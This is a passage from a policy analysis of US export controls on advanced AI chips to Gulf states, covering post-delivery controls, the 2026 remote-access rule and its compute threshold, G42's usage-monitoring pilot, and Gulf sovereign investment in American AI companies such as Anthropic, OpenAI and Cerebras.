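No other Middle Eastern country had the same status when the rule came out, and none is known to have received it since. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export certain military items*, notes that the UAE is the only member of A:5 that doesn't belong to any of the multilateral export control regimes. That exception will make it harder for Washington to tell Saudi Arabia or Qatar that they don't qualify.

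Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to seek a similar arrangement and doubts that a rule favouring the UAE over its neighbours can last. It is unclear whether any has formally asked for one, because governments usually make such requests in private.

Israel has less to gain from A:5 status than the others, because it would mainly help with military and dual-use goods. Israel is in Group A:6, which ranks below A:5 for licence exceptions, but BIS already exempts A:6 countries from the chip licence. A company in Tel Aviv can therefore normally buy Nvidia's best chips more easily than an unlisted one in Dubai.

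Saudi Arabia has the most to gain from a similar rule, because it remains in D:4 and Humain wants far more chips than it has permission to buy. Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to serve as a template if Washington considers other Gulf countries, while Squire Patton Boggs finds no sign in the text of whether BIS plans to use it again. A Saudi version could list the ministries and the American companies permanently and give Humain a deadline. Washington can still ask for something in exchange, since it hasn't yet given Riyadh this status. Qatar would have less use for the chips because it has so far been mainly an investor in AI.

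## What Washington controls after the chips arrive

If G42's exemption lapses in April 2027, the company will keep every chip already in its data centers, and no American official can switch them off. Export law, spare parts and inspections still give Washington some control over those chips. It has more control over chips G42 hasn't bought yet, because every data center eventually needs newer ones.

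### Export law after delivery

American AI chips stay under US export law wherever they go. The UAE rule in the Federal Register covers transfers within the country as well as shipments to it, so G42 would need a licence to sell used servers to an Emirati oil company that BIS hasn't approved. Under the export regulations, a "transfer" can also be a change in who uses an item or what they use it for, even if the item doesn't move, so BIS can set new conditions on servers that are already running.

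BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who can check that chips are where the exporter said they would be. These checks need Emirati consent. If a company or its government blocks one, BIS can list the company as unverified. It can later move the company to the Entity List, which cuts the company off from most American goods.

Replacement AI chips are also controlled, so BIS can block repairs that need them by refusing licences and suspending exceptions. Pumps, cables and power supplies are easier to find elsewhere. The controls also cover software for these chips, but copies already installed in a data center would keep working.

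American suppliers have more to fear from the law than Emirati owners do. The maximum civil fine for a large illegal sale is twice its value, so at the $50,000 per chip assumed earlier, illegally selling 35,000 chips could cost the exporter $3.5 billion. General Prohibition Ten also bars anyone from servicing, financing or using an item they know was involved in a violation. Washington would struggle to enforce this against a repair shop in Abu Dhabi, but Nvidia and the big server makers would almost certainly stop work.

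IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* argues that nobody can feasibly control who uses the chips after delivery to China. Use is easier to check in the UAE because American companies run some of the sites and US officials can visit. But those advantages depend on good relations, and a cut-off would put them at risk.

### The remote-access rule

BIS has long held that renting out computing power is not an export. It said so in a 2009 advisory opinion and again in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an Nvidia chip could therefore rent one abroad.

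The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, closes much of that gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

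The rule also requires a data center's owner or operator to get a licence if the data center starts supplying such companies after the chips are delivered. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this requirement applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export.

Data centers that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions could block later chip deliveries but would leave installed chips in place.

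#### How many chips the threshold allows

Computing power counts as significant when the chips' combined total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. If a chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts. The table uses Nvidia's approximate peak speeds.

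| Nvidia chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bits | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 200 |

Two other sources give a rough check. In an earlier rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000. The Institute for Progress paper *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* puts the B30A, which has half the B300's performance, at more than 18 times the US control threshold. If that threshold is the lowest one, 1,600, the B300's TPP would be just under 60,000.

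TPP exaggerates the B300's advantage for some work, because the chip's best score depends on 4-bit arithmetic, which is too imprecise for much of model training. The limit is small either way. The GB300s that Washington authorised for G42 contain essentially the same chip, and 35,000 of them add up to 175 times the threshold, so G42 could rent out less than 1 percent of them to Chinese companies before it needed a licence.

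The limit appears to cover all such customers of a data center together. If Core42 rented 30 B300s to each of ten Chinese companies, the total of 300 would exceed it. Morrison Foerster adds that data centers networked to share work as one system count as one data center. So an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer's chips across connected buildings.

The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media app. A Chinese app company could rent thousands of chips for this without the operator needing a licence. Somebody would then have to check that the company wasn't also training a language model on the chips.

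#### What it means for the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar

The remote-access rule applies even to companies on BIS's Emirati list, because the rule is in Part 744 of the regulations and being listed doesn't exempt a company from that part. G42, Core42 and the eight American companies can still receive chips for ordinary use without a licence, but they need one to give Chinese companies remote access above the threshold.

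The rule is still looser than Microsoft's 2024 licence because it allows Chinese companies a small amount of computing power and doesn't cover a Chinese citizen who works for, say, a French company.

The November rule also repealed the Biden administration's diffusion rule, including the worldwide licence requirement that BIS had been using to control the strongest chips in the UAE. Morrison Foerster's summary says licences are now required for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and for five named countries, and the UAE belongs to none of these. BIS describes the requirements for the five countries as additions to the current ones, so it probably meant to keep the Emirati requirement. An exporter with an unlisted Emirati customer would be wise to check whether it still needs a licence.

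Saudi Arabia and Qatar are still in D:4, so exports of advanced chips there already need a licence. The remote-access rule also limits how their data centers use the chips after they arrive. For example, Humain would need a licence to let MiniMax, the Chinese company that Saudi Arabia chose for an Arabic model, train that model on more than about 200 B300s. If Humain instead downloaded a finished MiniMax model and ran it for Saudi customers, the rule probably wouldn't apply, because MiniMax would not be using the computing power.

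The five named countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers unusually risky for smuggling. American companies there are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). They get no such exemption in Saudi Arabia or Qatar, so Microsoft can equip a site in Malaysia more easily than one in Riyadh.

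BIS also warns governments that if they tolerate evasion, it may restrict their exports to the United States, require new chip licences or lower their status in the export rules. A downgrade is a bigger threat to the UAE than to its neighbours, because the UAE has just gained the most favoured status.

Gulf governments couldn't have predicted the November rule from the generosity of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in July. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

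### The system G42 agreed to build

To enforce a limit on Chinese users, US officials need to know who is using the chips. On 24 February 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that G42 had agreed to build what he called a "common operating picture" of the clusters it owns in the UAE. This could let US officials see who the users are.

Helberg said the pilot could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was using the clusters in breach of US export rules, according to a news report carried by MEXC. The pilot relies on cryptographic tracking and real-time verification, according to Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing. G42 could, for example, have each server sign a record of every job, so that any later change to the record could be detected. Neither Helberg nor G42 has explained the design in that much detail.

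It is also unclear who will see the data. Helberg spoke of policymakers, while the Emirati embassy speaks of American partners, which could include companies. The answer matters a lot to G42's other customers, because a full record of computing jobs could reveal what an Emirati ministry or a foreign bank is working on.

It is not yet publicly known whether the system works. Helberg was describing a pilot and added "if successful". No results had appeared by early December, although G42 had been able to buy chips without a licence for almost five months.

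Even a working system would leave gaps. It covers clusters that G42 owns, so it wouldn't monitor Microsoft's servers or any chips at Stargate UAE that belong to an American partner. It might also record a customer's name without showing whom the customer is acting for. Huawei probably used another company, Sophgo, to obtain nearly three million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The system also isn't known to let American officials stop a job. If they saw a violation, they would have to either ask G42 to act or withhold future chips from it.

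Helberg hopes to extend the system to Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on supply chains for critical minerals and AI technology. He launched it in December 2025 with countries including Japan, South Korea, Israel and Australia, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). Qatar and the UAE joined the following month. Legis1's *State Department's Helberg Pitches "Pax Silica" to House Foreign Affairs Panel* (2026) says the administration was courting allies as partners while threatening them with tariffs. Some allies may be reluctant to give Washington a live view of their data centers. G42 had a stronger reason to agree because it needed to persuade officials who distrusted it.

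### Location checks and the bills in Congress

Chips could also help verify their own location. One method uses a trusted server to send a chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. For a server in Abu Dhabi, that limit would rule out China but not southern Iran, so the checks would need several servers or a shorter time limit.

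The Chip Security Act would require exporters to build location checks into controlled chips. According to CNAS, Nvidia has reportedly developed technology that begins to make this possible. The checks would help reveal smuggling, but CNAS considers it virtually impossible to stop prohibited users from reaching chips through the cloud, even if the checks are reliable. The requirement would apply to new exports, so it would probably not cover the chips already in Abu Dhabi.

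Three other bills matter less directly to the Gulf:

- The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to cloud computing. The House passed it in January 2026, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House passes bill*, but the Senate is not known to have done so. It would give BIS a firmer legal basis for rules like the one it issued in November.
- The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block chip sales to China and other adversaries, much as it can with arms sales.
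- The MATCH Act would press allies to match US controls on chipmaking equipment. If that slowed Huawei's production, Gulf buyers would have fewer alternatives.

After Huang resigned from Nvidia in November, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, urged Congress to pass the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH acts, Hancock reports. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wanted chip controls in the annual defence bill. Congress was still considering this on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

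### How long a cut-off would take to hurt

If Washington cut off chip supplies, a company with a full data center would notice little at first, because the chips it already had would keep working. The immediate harm would fall on companies still waiting for chips to fill their buildings.

Its position would worsen as competitors bought better chips. Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, and in 2022 the US began restricting exports to China of chips at roughly that level of performance, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The B300, released in 2025, has about 12 times the A100's total processing performance (TPP). That is a doubling about every 17 months, although part of the gain came from using numbers with fewer bits.

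The estimate below therefore assumes a slower pace, with performance doubling every two years. It also assumes that 5 percent of the chips fail each year and that the owner can't replace them. The failure rate is a guess, but the result depends much more on how fast new chips improve. Cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years, so most of the chips should still work after they stop being competitive.

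| Years after the cut-off | Chips still working | Computing power compared with the original number of new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 67% |
| 2 | 90% | 45% |
| 3 | 86% | 30% |
| 5 | 77% | 14% |

The data center falls to half the computing power of a newly equipped one after about 21 months, or after 15 months if performance keeps doubling every 17 months. Well before then, its owner would find it hard to train leading models, since competitors would also be adding chips. A ministry that uses the chips to answer citizens' questions could keep doing so for years, especially where cheap electricity makes up for their lower efficiency.

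This slow decline gives the buyer time to look for another supplier. If Washington cut G42 off in April 2027, G42's chips would reach the halfway point around January 2029. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960, with performance close to the H200's, at the end of 2027, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Ascend 960 would be a poor replacement for a GB300, but it might be good enough for expansion.

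Huawei may also have more chips to sell by then. The same post cites a CNAS estimate that Huawei's 2026 output would equal 390,000 H200s. On that basis, replacing 35,000 GB300s would take a fifth to a third of the year's production, depending on how one compares the chips, down from nearly three quarters of 2025 production. Chinese companies would still compete for those chips, so G42 couldn't count on getting them.

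### Would tighter control drive buyers away?

The remote-access rule could make buyers avoid American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule has no minimum, so it can apply to a foreign-made machine even if American chips make up only a small part of it. Washington took a similar approach to satellites in 1999, when Congress placed commercial satellites under arms-export rules. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space then began selling satellites that it advertised as free of the American parts those rules covered.

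AI chips are harder to replace than satellite parts, at least while Huawei has few to spare. That gives Washington considerable freedom to add conditions, but the terms it sets today may influence what Gulf companies buy in 2029, when Huawei's chips could be a closer alternative to American ones.

Some conditions also burden the host more than others. A limit on Chinese customers costs a Gulf data center some revenue, but while chips are scarce it can rent them to other customers. The November rule may even help the UAE attract those customers, because non-American companies in Malaysia and Singapore now need licences that G42 doesn't need until April. Monitoring that exposes the host's own work is a greater burden, similar to the limits on flying the F-35 that made the jet less attractive to Abu Dhabi.

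Washington also weakens its case by allowing direct chip sales to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that Washington was sending mixed signals as early as January, when the government reopened a route for H200 sales to China while members of Congress were trying to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. By late 2026, Washington had approved nearly 900,000 AI chips for China, while a data center in Abu Dhabi needed permission to rent the equivalent of 758 H200s to Chinese companies. Emirati officials could reasonably suspect that the rule protects American sales as well as security.

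The limit on Chinese use is still worth keeping, because it addresses the main security concern and is a fairly small burden on Gulf buyers. Washington should be more careful about demanding to see everything G42's customers do, or the ability to shut chips down remotely. Either would give Gulf governments a reason to keep their most sensitive work on other hardware, even if it were slower.

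## Gulf money in American AI companies

A chip cutoff would hurt the United States more if American AI companies relied on Gulf investors as well as Gulf customers. MGX, the Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, owns shares in the rivals OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Qatar's sovereign fund has also invested in Anthropic. A company that couldn't raise enough money elsewhere would have a strong reason to lobby against anything that angered these shareholders.

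### What the Gulf investors own

Private companies rarely publish what each investor paid. The table therefore gives the total raised in five funding rounds that included a Gulf state fund, which is the most that fund could have invested. Many of the figures come from Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, a November 2026 article in the Emirati newspaper Gulf News. QIA is the Qatar Investment Authority, and Databricks sells software that helps businesses build AI applications with their own data.

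| Funding round | Gulf state funds | Amount raised | Value of the company | Whole round as a share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MGX, QIA | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | MGX | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | MGX, QIA | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |
| Databricks, 2026 | MGX | $5 billion | $190 billion | 2.6% |
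| OpenAI, November 2026 (first part) | MGX | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | 0.9% |

In the biggest rounds, the Gulf share was much smaller than the ceiling. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied $110 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion, so MGX and all the other investors together supplied about $12 billion, for 1.4 percent of the company. GIC (2026), the Singaporean state fund that helped lead Anthropic's May round, named MGX as one of 18 "significant investors" in it. Zawya reports that QIA also took part, but GIC's list doesn't include it, so QIA probably put in less. QIA first invested in Anthropic in September 2025, in a $13 billion round.

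MGX's stake in Anthropic is easier to estimate because Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. At the closing price on 19 November, MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion. Assuming its shares were worth three times what it had paid for them, the stake was worth $30 billion. That is 2 percent of $1.5 trillion, the value some investors put on Anthropic before the listing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). If the shares had only doubled, the stake would be worth $40 billion, or 2.7 percent.

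OpenAI's autumn funding round depended more on the Gulf. TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方* relayed reports that a group of Emirati investors, including MGX, was expected to be the largest investor, with several billion dollars, while SoftBank and the American fund Coatue were each discussing several hundred million. Even if the Emirati group had bought everything sold in the first part of the round, it would have gained less than 1 percent of OpenAI.

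Saudi Arabia has a smaller known position. Humain announced a $3 billion investment in xAI in February 2026, the same month that Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI in exchange for shares. The Public Investment Fund therefore has an indirect interest in SpaceX through Humain, but it has no publicly known direct stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. MGX, which had joined a $20 billion xAI funding round, also owns SpaceX shares.

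Some Gulf money is private. Hussain Sajwani, a Dubai property developer, paid $50 million in 2024 for Anthropic shares that had belonged to the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He now values them at about $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. At that value, the shares would be about 0.2 percent of the company.

MGX has gone furthest in data centers. It and partners including the American investment company BlackRock bought all of Aligned Data Centers, an American developer, in a deal valued at about $40 billion. The partners then committed another $5 billion to expand it. The ownership split isn't public.

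#### Votes and board seats

MGX can't choose any of Anthropic's directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). Shareholders elect the other three, but a special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes in that election, enough to outvote MGX and all other outside shareholders combined.

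MGX's own vote is tiny in any case. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, both in non-voting shares, so at most 72 percent of the stock carries the remaining 49.9 percent of the votes. If MGX has 2 percent of the stock, all in voting shares, it has about 1.4 percent of the general vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before its listing, describes the holders of non-voting shares as mainly strategic business partners, which suggests that MGX, a financial investor, has voting shares.

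The nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI has had the right to appoint the company's directors since a restructuring in October 2025. MGX isn't known to have a seat on OpenAI's board either.

### Pledges and money spent

The UAE's ten-year pledge of $1.4 trillion averages $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the country's annual output. Emirati state funds have large savings and can move money from other countries, so the figure isn't impossible. But the two governments haven't published a full list of the investments that count, which makes the pledge hard to check.

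MGX's own fund closed with $49 billion of commitments, $4 billion above its target, and had invested in 14 companies. A commitment is firmer than a diplomatic pledge because investors must hand over the money when the fund asks for it, but it still isn't money spent. If MGX spent the full $49 billion in the United States, it would cover 3.5 percent of the pledge. MGX also invests elsewhere, including in a French computing project with the AI company Mistral and in Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company in London.

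Some of the money isn't Emirati, either. MGX took money from outside investors for the first time in this fund (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*). Those investors want a return, so it would be awkward for MGX to sell good assets at a loss to help Abu Dhabi in a dispute.

Investment totals also combine purchases that have very different effects. Sajwani's $50 million went to FTX's bankruptcy estate, and Anthropic received none of it. Most of the price of Aligned would likewise have gone to its previous owners. The extra $5 billion can pay for new buildings and equipment. Only new spending of this kind shows how much Gulf money has added to American computing power, and figures for it are far harder to find than the headline totals.

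### How shares could turn into influence

A fund can't take back the money it paid a company for shares, so its best source of influence is the next funding round. A company that expects to need several billion dollars next year has a reason to stay on good terms with an investor that could provide it, even if nobody makes a threat.

Anthropic will probably need much more money eventually. Zinner puts its commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. In the short term, it has plenty. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before listing and expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale after costs. Payments due in the year from 30 September come to $70.7 billion. At that rate, the combined $248 billion in cash alone would last three and a half years, although the payments may well rise.

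OpenAI was in a weaker position that autumn. It had hoped to raise up to $30 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation, but by early November it had closed $11 billion at $1.25 trillion. If investors were scarce, the largest one would matter more to OpenAI. However, sources quoted by Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock-market listing, which suggests that OpenAI could have managed without it.

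Gulf investors may influence American AI companies without asking for anything. A company with Emirati shareholders and a data center in the UAE, such as OpenAI, can see that a dispute between Washington and Abu Dhabi would be bad for business. But the effect of the shareholding is hard to separate from that of the data center, since Microsoft lobbied for looser export rules without raising money in the UAE.

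#### What CFIUS can stop

CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investments, can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. A 2018 law also lets it review smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can review these stakes if the investor gets a board seat or board observer, access to non-public technical information, or a role in important decisions about the technology or data.

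Some deals require a filing with CFIUS in advance, such as when an investor at least 49 percent owned by a foreign government buys at least a quarter of the votes in such a company. If CFIUS finds a security risk, it can negotiate conditions, and the president can block the deal or order the investor to sell.

CFIUS's rules encourage Gulf funds to accept passive shares. A fund that wants a quick deal gives up board seats and technical access, which leaves CFIUS little or nothing to review. This makes Gulf capital safer for the United States, but because the rules were written to address ownership, they don't cover a passive shareholder's influence over the next funding round, or the influence of a customer that buys most of what a company sells.

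In May 2025 the Treasury also announced a "Known Investor" pilot to make reviews easier and approvals faster for some investors, which the UAE had wanted for years.

### Anthropic's debate in July 2025

Anthropic had more reason than most companies to hesitate to take Gulf money. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that democracies should set the terms for introducing powerful AI. The American Bazaar reported that the company had also refused Saudi investment.

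In July 2025 Amodei told staff in an internal message that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Amodei accepted that this would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. The argument for seeking the investment was that Anthropic needed the capital to compete. Amodei wrote that refusing to let any bad person benefit from the company's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

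Anthropic planned to take Gulf money as a purely financial investment, which is more consistent with its views on export controls than it may look. The company wanted to keep the most powerful data centers in democratic countries, and a small stake in a San Francisco company doesn't give an investor control of any data center. A critic could reply that a company planning several more funding rounds can't keep the relationship purely financial, because it will want the same investors to invest again.

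Anthropic did go back to them. QIA invested two months after the message. MGX, a Gulf state fund, already had a stake by February 2026, when it helped lead the $30 billion round, one of Anthropic's largest. Less than a year earlier, the company had worried about taking Gulf money at all. MGX bought more shares in May and again in the November listing.

There is no public evidence that these investors asked Anthropic to change its position on chip exports. But the company hasn't really faced the test Amodei's critics had in mind, because investors were eager to buy throughout this period. A company with many offers can easily refuse an unwelcome request, but refusing would be harder after a market crash.

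### Cerebras and its largest customer

The chipmaker Cerebras depended on the Gulf far more than Anthropic or OpenAI did. G42 provided 83 percent of Cerebras's revenue in 2023 and 87 percent in the first half of 2024. Cerebras supplied G42 with computing clusters and services under contracts worth billions of dollars.

G42 was also a shareholder, having bought about 1 percent of Cerebras for $40 million in 2021, according to EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras*. It later agreed to buy another 22.9 million shares for $335 million, and could buy more at a 17.5 percent discount in some circumstances. Cerebras hoped to list at a valuation of $7 billion to $8 billion, at which $335 million would buy less than 5 percent of the company.

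Cerebras and G42 voluntarily notified CFIUS of the share purchase, which at first involved voting shares. Officials were worried about G42's past ties to Huawei, and their review delayed Cerebras' stock-market listing for months. The listing could have raised up to $1 billion from other investors, much more than the fairly small Emirati investment under review.

In early 2025 Cerebras and G42 changed their agreement so that G42 would get only non-voting shares. EnterpriseAM, citing Cerebras' prospectus, reports that this made a CFIUS review unnecessary and let the companies withdraw their notice. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee say instead that CFIUS approved the investment on 31 March 2025, and they count the approval as a favour to the UAE. Both accounts may describe the same event, since CFIUS could have ended the case by accepting that it had nothing left to review. If so, G42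 gave up voting shares to get that result, which weakens the senators' claim that it was a favour.

The switch to non-voting shares did little to reduce Cerebras's larger dependence on G42's orders. G42 could have hurt Cerebras much more by cancelling orders than by voting its shares, and CFIUS has no power over a customer's decision to stop buying. The orders also gave Cerebras a reason to want easier exports. After the share deal went through, its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, publicly thanked President Trump and the UAE's leaders. Cerebras later hired engineers in the UAE and planned a supercomputer in Abu Dhabi.

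Cerebras also signed a contract worth more than $10 billion with OpenAI in January 2026, and went public later that year. The contract was likely to make Cerebras less dependent on Abu Dhabi. But it had taken years to find a customer of that size, and a sudden loss of G42's orders in 2024 might have ruined the company before then.

A Gulf buyer had power over Cerebras, an American company, but that gave Abu Dhabi very little power over the American government. Cerebras earned $136 million in the first half of 2024, and Nvidia dominated the AI chip market, so Washington could have tolerated the buyer's power over the company.

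### World Liberty Financial

One Emirati investment reached the president's family directly. Trump and his sons launched the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff and his sons. Witkoff later became Trump's special envoy to the Middle East. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, the firm Aryam Investment 1 agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for about $500 million.

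In *American National Security For Sale*, Senate Banking Democrats link Aryam to Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman. Citing press reports, they say Trump family entities received at least $187 million up front and the Witkoff family at least $31 million. Together, these sums are more than two fifths of the price.

G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board. Another G42 executive became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42. This gave Sheikh Tahnoon's side representation at the Trump family's company, while MGX has no such representation at Anthropic. The stake became public only when The Wall Street Journal reported it on 31 January 2026, after the administration had decided on G42's first chips.

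#### How MGX used the stablecoin

A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Its issuer takes a dollar for each token, holds the money in safe assets such as government debt, and keeps the interest. World Liberty issues a stablecoin called USD1.

In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use USD1 to pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The $2 billion bought a stake in Binance and wasn't a payment to the Trumps. But someone had to put up $2 billion in ordinary money to create the tokens, and World Liberty could earn interest on that money until the holder cashed the tokens in. The value of USD1 in circulation rose from $127 million to more than $2.1 billion.

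Binance still held more than $2 billion of the tokens that July. The senators cite a Bloomberg estimate that a 4 percent return would bring in $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million. MGX could have paid in dollars or a better-established stablecoin at no obvious disadvantage, so it is fair to ask why it chose this one.

#### The allegation and the denial

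The senators list ten decisions since the investment that helped the UAE or companies close to it. They include:

- the decision to drop the AI diffusion rule and the draft agreement on 500,000 chips a year, both in May 2025
- a $1.4 billion arms sale that month, over objections in Congress about Emirati support for a militia in Sudan
- the end of a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lawsuit against Binance in the same month, and a pardon for its founder, Changpeng Zhao, in October
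- the authorization of 35,000 chips for G42 in November
- the deal that gave MGX 15 percent of TikTok's American business in January 2026

They say these decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. That is weaker than saying they have proof of one.

Trump said in February 2026 that he hadn't known about the investment and that his sons handled the business. The White House says that his assets are in a trust managed by his children and that he has no conflict of interest. A trust run by close relatives keeps Trump out of daily decisions, but his family still has a financial interest in the results.

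The public record shows payments followed by favourable decisions, but no document connects the two. Several of the decisions have other good explanations. The administration dropped the diffusion rule for every country, and Nvidia had lobbied hard against it. Humain got the same chip allowance as G42, although the senators describe no Saudi investment in World Liberty. G42's long wait for its licence also counts against the idea that the sheikh had bought the policy.

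The Binance decisions are harder to explain away, because Binance had itself done business with World Liberty. But the SEC also dropped cases against other cryptocurrency companies in 2025, including Coinbase.

The senators have less support for describing MGX as owned by Sheikh Tahnoon. He has great influence over it, but the state-owned fund Mubadala also backs it, so the money involved was largely the state's. The stake in World Liberty looks much more like a personal investment.

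Even without a bribe, the investment may have weakened American leverage. If Washington cut off the UAE, Trump's family could lose a valuable partner, in addition to any harm to the United States. Emirati officials could reasonably consider this when deciding how seriously to take an American threat. The UAE's advantage wouldn't outlast Trump's presidency, and it might make the next administration more hostile.

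### Could the Gulf investors walk away?

If Washington stopped chip exports to the UAE and MGX retaliated by selling all its Anthropic shares, Anthropic would keep the cash it had already raised. The sale could push the share price down, making it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money or pay staff in shares, but other investors would probably buy the shares. Investors reportedly ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer in the $81 billion public sale, leaving about $490 billion of orders unfilled. Investors inflate their orders when they expect to get only part of them, but a tenth of the unfilled orders would cover a $30 billion or $40 billion stake.

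MGX would bear much of the loss itself. Anthropic's share price fell from $97.17 on 19 November to $88.91 the next day, which would have cut the value of a $30 billion stake by more than $2.5 billion. A rushed sale could easily cost MGX as much. Anthropic's finances hardly changed that day, because investors were trading the shares with each other.

Refusing to join a future round would be a better threat. OpenAI raised $11 billion by selling about 0.88 percent of the company. If the Emirati group had pulled out and OpenAI had needed to cut its valuation by a fifth, to $1 trillion, it would have had to sell 1.1 percent to raise the same amount. Existing shareholders would have given up only an extra 0.22 percent of the company, worth $2.75 billion at the original valuation. A well-publicised failure just before OpenAI tried to list would have been a greater danger to the company.

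Anthropic has several ways to replace Gulf money. Alongside its listing, it raised $26 billion from seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, but $12.5 billion of that replaced financing that Google and AMD had already offered. American asset managers and Singapore's state funds also joined the May round. In a downturn, these investors might all become cautious at once, and a state fund with a long horizon would then be much harder to replace.

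MGX would find it harder to exit Aligned quickly, because few buyers can afford a $40 billion company. It could hold back its share of the expansion money, which might delay the opening of some American data centers. But it couldn't move the buildings, and American law would still apply to them.

Investing in American companies carries a risk that Gulf governments rarely mention in public. The president can freeze foreign property in an emergency, as the United States did with Russian central bank reserves in 2022. Doing this to a partner that hosts American forces would be extreme and would frighten other investors, so Washington could not threaten it lightly. But the more Abu Dhabi invests in American companies, the more of its money is within reach of American courts and sanctions officials.

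Supplying electricity might eventually give Gulf states more leverage over American AI companies than owning shares in them does. OpenAI could find another investor in months, but if it trained its main models in Abu Dhabi, replacing a gigawatt of computing power could take years. CEPA, a Washington think tank, warned in 2025 that Saudi Arabia and the UAE could gain immense long-term leverage if American companies came to depend on Gulf energy to train their models. The companies didn't yet depend on it in late 2026, when little or none of Stargate UAE was running.
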